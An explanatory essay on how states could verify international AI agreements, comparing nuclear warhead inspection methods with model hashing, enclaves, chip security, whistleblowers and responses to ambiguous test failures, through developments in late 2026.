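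Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, review two approaches, both based mainly on measuring radiation. In the attribute approach, the two states agree on properties a warhead should have, such as more than 2 kg of plutonium. In the template approach, inspectors record the radiation pattern of a reference warhead and compare other warheads with it. The pattern can be as simple as the 16 numbers that an American system called TRIS uses to identify warhead components, according to Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

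Attribute tests are easier to cheat than template comparisons because the host knows the agreed thresholds, and so knows how much material it can remove without failing. An object that held 4 kg of plutonium could lose 1.9 kg and still pass a 2 kg test. A template comparison would probably reveal the loss, provided the reference is reliable.

Laboratories in the United States, Russia and China have built attribute systems, and Britain and Norway developed one together. American scientists demonstrated theirs to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in 2000, and Russian scientists demonstrated theirs to a joint audience at Sarov in 2009. The systems were meant to be used at Mayak, a Russian storage site for plutonium from weapons. Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium in unclassified forms there, so nobody used the systems to check warhead components.

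### Showing the inspector only pass or fail

A detector that measures a warhead collects secret data. The usual solution is an information barrier, a machine that analyses the data internally and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

The host has to be sure that the machine leaks nothing beyond its result, since a hidden signal might carry the warhead's design to the inspector. The inspector has to be sure that the machine works as designed and has no hidden function that turns the light green for a fake, although the host probably stored it before the visit and could have tampered with it. Yan and Glaser regard both worries as serious obstacles to using such machines. One American project tried to reduce these worries by buying ordinary commercial parts blind and selecting among them at random.

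*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposes a measurement that never collects the secret. It explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to convince Bob of this without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in those buckets too.

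If each bag holds 7 marbles and each bucket already held 5,312, Bob finds 5,319 in both buckets and can't tell how many came from the bags. If the bags held 7 and 5, Alice could make the totals match only by preparing one uneven pair of buckets, and Bob would leave that pair uncounted one time in ten.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors, which would normally record an image of the inside. The host preloads the detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same count and the inspector sees a blank result.

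The host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two detector arrays, and the inspector decides at the last moment which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A host with a fake has to guess her choice. The inspector's confidence is 50% after one round and 95% after five (Glaser 2015).

In the 2012 computer simulations, the comparison detected a simplified warhead core missing 800 grams of plutonium and another with lead in place of the plutonium. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that a group led by Sébastien Philippe of Princeton later compared real objects without revealing sensitive information about them.

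### Where the first template comes from

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found a gap they saw no way around. The measurements show only that the objects are alike. Every object a state presents could match the others and still be an empty container, unless the inspectors have some independent reason to believe that the reference is a warhead.

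The usual suggestion is to choose the reference warhead at random from those on deployed missiles, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The inspectors then have to keep track of that warhead, because every later comparison uses it.

The Sandia group also noted that physical tests are slower and messier than cryptographic ones. Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, which limits how often inspectors can repeat it. A genuine warhead could fail if someone positioned it badly, and the failed image would reveal part of the secret pattern. The group still considered the inspector's late choice of object and detector one of the proposal's main strengths, and it would work with other kinds of measurement.

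### What carries over to AI models

Most parts of a warhead inspection have a counterpart in the methods for models:

| Warhead | AI model |
|---|---|
| Agreed attributes | A limit on the score in a test of a dangerous ability |
| Template | The hash of the committed weights, or a reference model |
| Information barrier | An enclave or closed room that releases only the result |
| Late choice of object and detector | Random sampling after the state has committed to its records |
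| Reference taken from a deployed missile | Reference taken from a system in daily use |

The Sandia group's objection also applies here. A state could commit to a weak model, submit it for testing and install it in every office that inspectors visit, and all the hashes would match, just as all the empty containers would.

A reference model taken from a computer system in daily use is less reliable than a reference warhead taken from a missile. A missile carries only a few warheads, and the state depends on them. A computer system can use a weak model for most requests and a strong one for a few, so the model inspectors find there may not be the one the state values.

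A bigger difference between models and warheads is that models can be copied. A state that gives up a warhead for dismantling has one fewer, but a state that deletes a model in front of inspectors loses nothing if it has another copy. Inspectors can attach a tag to a warhead and look for it a year later, but a tag on a file does not stay with its copies. The state can also change a copy's abilities by fine-tuning, which may take little computing, whereas changing a warhead takes a specialised factory.

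Nuclear inspectors can also keep accounts of plutonium and enriched uranium, which are hard to make. The nearest equivalent for AI is accounting for chips, but a hidden model needs few of them.

Models are easier to check than nuclear warheads in one respect. Radiation measurements vary slightly, so inspectors have to allow for noise. The hashes of two model files either match or don't, and inspectors can quickly repeat the comparison as often as they like. They can therefore be very confident that the two files are identical, but they can't learn from the comparison whether a third file exists.

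### Chips that neither side trusts

An information barrier for AI would need far more complicated electronics than one for warheads. Cankaya says arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. In one experiment, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon. The change added no circuits, did not alter the layout and was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

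Researchers disagree about what to do. Scher and Thiergart favour work on a device that would attach to existing AI chips and check what they do, housed in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Baker and colleagues want AI chip developers to adopt openly published security designs that many experts have examined. Cankaya recommends giving low priority to chips that both states would trust, because nobody can prove that a complex chip contains no sabotage and replacing AI hardware takes years.

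Cankaya's alternative is the network-recording design described earlier, in which each state relies only on its own computers. The verifier could hide a message in the light that carries its signals, which checking their content would not detect, so the tested state's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back. This removes anything hidden in the light's colour or brightness, and sending the new signal in batches or at random times removes anything hidden in its timing. A splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which checks that the tested state has not altered the content.

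A cheating state would have to make the verifier's equipment, and perhaps a third country's, produce the same false result at the same time. But it could practise the attack on replicas in secret and use it only once it worked reliably.

The history of warhead inspection supports Cankaya's doubts about shared electronics. The alternative relies heavily on guards and inspectors, who must make sure that every cable goes where it should and that nobody replaces a device. Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another.

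### Estimates of what could be ready

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and install various mechanisms. They rated all of those below as medium difficulty, meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably produce the missing technology in a year:

| Mechanism | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Hashes, computed in enclaves, that link training, evaluation and deployment | 1–4 years |
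| A secure record of every change to a model | 1–3 years |
| Evaluations in enclaves that protect both sides' secrets | 1–4 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years |
| The tamper-resistant device for AI chips | 2–5 years |
| Proof that tests brought out a model's full abilities | 1–5 years |

These estimates assume political commitment comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call them quick and preliminary and have low confidence in most of them. They add that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a test revealed everything the system can do.

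Two years later, the evidence is mixed. The 2026 Gemini pilot ran an evaluation with secret questions in an enclave, which is part of what the table describes, but it used a small model and a cooperative company. No government has made an effort on the scale the estimates assume, so the estimates have not been shown to be wrong.

Harack and colleagues (2025) conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked. Most of the agreements discussed here are rules of this kind, including a limit on the models that a cyber agency may use.

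They expect much less for weapons that carry their own AI, where verification would remain limited even after five years, partly because armies would not let rivals examine the equipment. An inspector might one day confirm which model runs in a military data centre, but would have little hope of doing the same for a drone.

### Six layers of evidence

Because every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose six that work largely independently. In principle, a complete version of any one could verify an agreement:

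| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed view of what chips do | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved security problems |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Inspectors can add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure, for example, electricity use | Inspectors can add them to existing data centres | Probably need separate trusted computers for analysis |
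| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with precedents, and ready now | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | A state can do it alone | Uncertain results that are hard to show to others |

The three verification methods that rely on people could start first. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a list of open problems. Their conclusions come from published work, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, not from trials.

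A whistleblower could expose a substitution that leaves no technical trace. Suppose 50 people know that the state submitted the wrong model, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 64%. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 10%. Swapping a file takes very few people, but using the hidden model takes more because someone has to maintain it and agencies have to act on its answers. Whistleblower programmes should therefore reach the model's users as well as its developers.

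Besides looking for signs of a stronger model in use, intelligence agencies could steal a rival's model and test the copy, as Scher and Thiergart mention. The rival would then no longer choose which model is tested, but the agency would still have to know that it had stolen the one in use. It would also have difficulty publishing its findings without revealing how it obtained them.

Combining layers helps only if they fail for different reasons. If each had an independent 30% chance of revealing a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the six did. But a state that ran its hidden model in an unknown building with a small, loyal staff would weaken most of them at once. Its recorded traffic would look normal, few people could report the violation, and the people inspectors interviewed might know nothing about it.

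### Mismatches with innocent causes

In a large system, checks would routinely fail for innocent reasons, such as a faulty bit in a stored file. If one check in 10,000 failed this way and inspectors made 3,000 checks a day, they would see about 110 such failures a year. A cheating state could hide a few real violations among them and blame the equipment.

Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every failure as cheating, and cites the mistaken American belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

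Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that the other state is cheating, and has a test that catches 95% of cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of honest states. If the test flags the state, the chance that it is cheating is only 50%, because cheating was unlikely before the test. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the state, the chance rises to 95%. The second test must use different equipment, since repeating a test on the same faulty machine may only repeat the fault.

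Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear findings in steps:

1. **Clarification.** The verifier asks for an explanation. Arms-control agreements have used standing commissions of experts from both sides for such questions.
2. **Focused investigation.** Inspectors check the suspicious site, activity or group of employees more intensively.
3. **More intrusive checks.** The tests reveal more than a yes or no, and more people may look at the state's records. In the last resort, the verifier reads the code, which gives up the protection of secrets.
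4. **Precautionary pause.** In extreme cases, the verifier demands that the state switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation.
5. **Partial penalties.** The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a state can't profit from a series of small, ambiguous violations.

If a deployed model's hash did not match, the state's record of updates and a comparison of the old and new hash trees might explain why. If they did not, the inspectors could sample more answers from the same servers and test the new model in the closed room.

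Cankaya adds that the states should test the equipment beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and should agree on a procedure that always ends by attributing a failure either to a technical error or to cheating. The draft leaves open how to design such a procedure. A clever cheater would imitate the typical false alarms, so even a well-tested list of them would not always distinguish errors from cheating.

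States may also want a test to fail. The Sandia group notes that a host might fail on purpose to keep a rival uncertain, and gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons. A state might similarly want others to believe that its AI is stronger than it is.

### Deterring a state that has to stay hidden

An inspection system doesn't have to make cheating impossible. A state that stays in an agreement while breaking it has to avoid being caught, unlike an open enemy, who can attack again after each failure. Cankaya takes from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who will not cheat if

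$$pC>G,$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection, $C$ the cost of being caught and $G$ the expected gain. If being caught costs five times as much as the state expects to gain, a detection probability above 20% is enough.

If each week of cheating carries a 1% risk of detection, a year of cheating carries a risk of about 41%. This favours random checks that continue for as long as the agreement lasts.

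A state is harder to deter if it can blame detections on technical faults. Suppose the gain from cheating, $G$, is 1, the penalty if caught, $C$, is 5, and the probability of detection, $p$, is 30%. The expected penalty is 1.5, which is more than the gain. If the state can pass off half of all detections as technical faults, the expected penalty falls to 0.75, which is less than the gain. Reducing innocent failures makes this excuse less believable, so it can deter cheating as much as catching more violations does.

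The consequences of being caught also depend on whether other countries believe the accusation. In an ordinary zero-knowledge exchange, the verifier can't use a record of the conversation to convince anyone else, since he could have invented it. The Sandia group points out that in arms control both sides want to convince third parties, so they need records that can do this. States should therefore prefer evidence that others can check, such as dated commitments and proofs that anyone can verify.

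Deterrence is weakest when a state expects a large gain from cheating briefly. If a few months with a forbidden model would give it a lasting military advantage, it might accept near-certain detection later. The verifier would then need to detect the violation quickly as well as reliably, and checking a sample of last year's records would reveal it too late.

### Practice in late 2026

Governments and companies have begun to create some of the institutions such an agreement would need. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Evaluators inside a company are better placed to follow a model from training to release, but they would still need to check the hashes and the systems that serve customers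 to confirm which model they are seeing.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor could ask for proof that the tested model is the one in use, but none of these three measures provides that proof by itself.

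The United States and China agreed in the same month to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither measure gives one state access to the other's models, so the question of model identity does not yet arise between them. The dialogue could still help with verification if experts from both countries used it to agree on simple technical matters, such as how to hash a model file and which faults the equipment is likely to produce.
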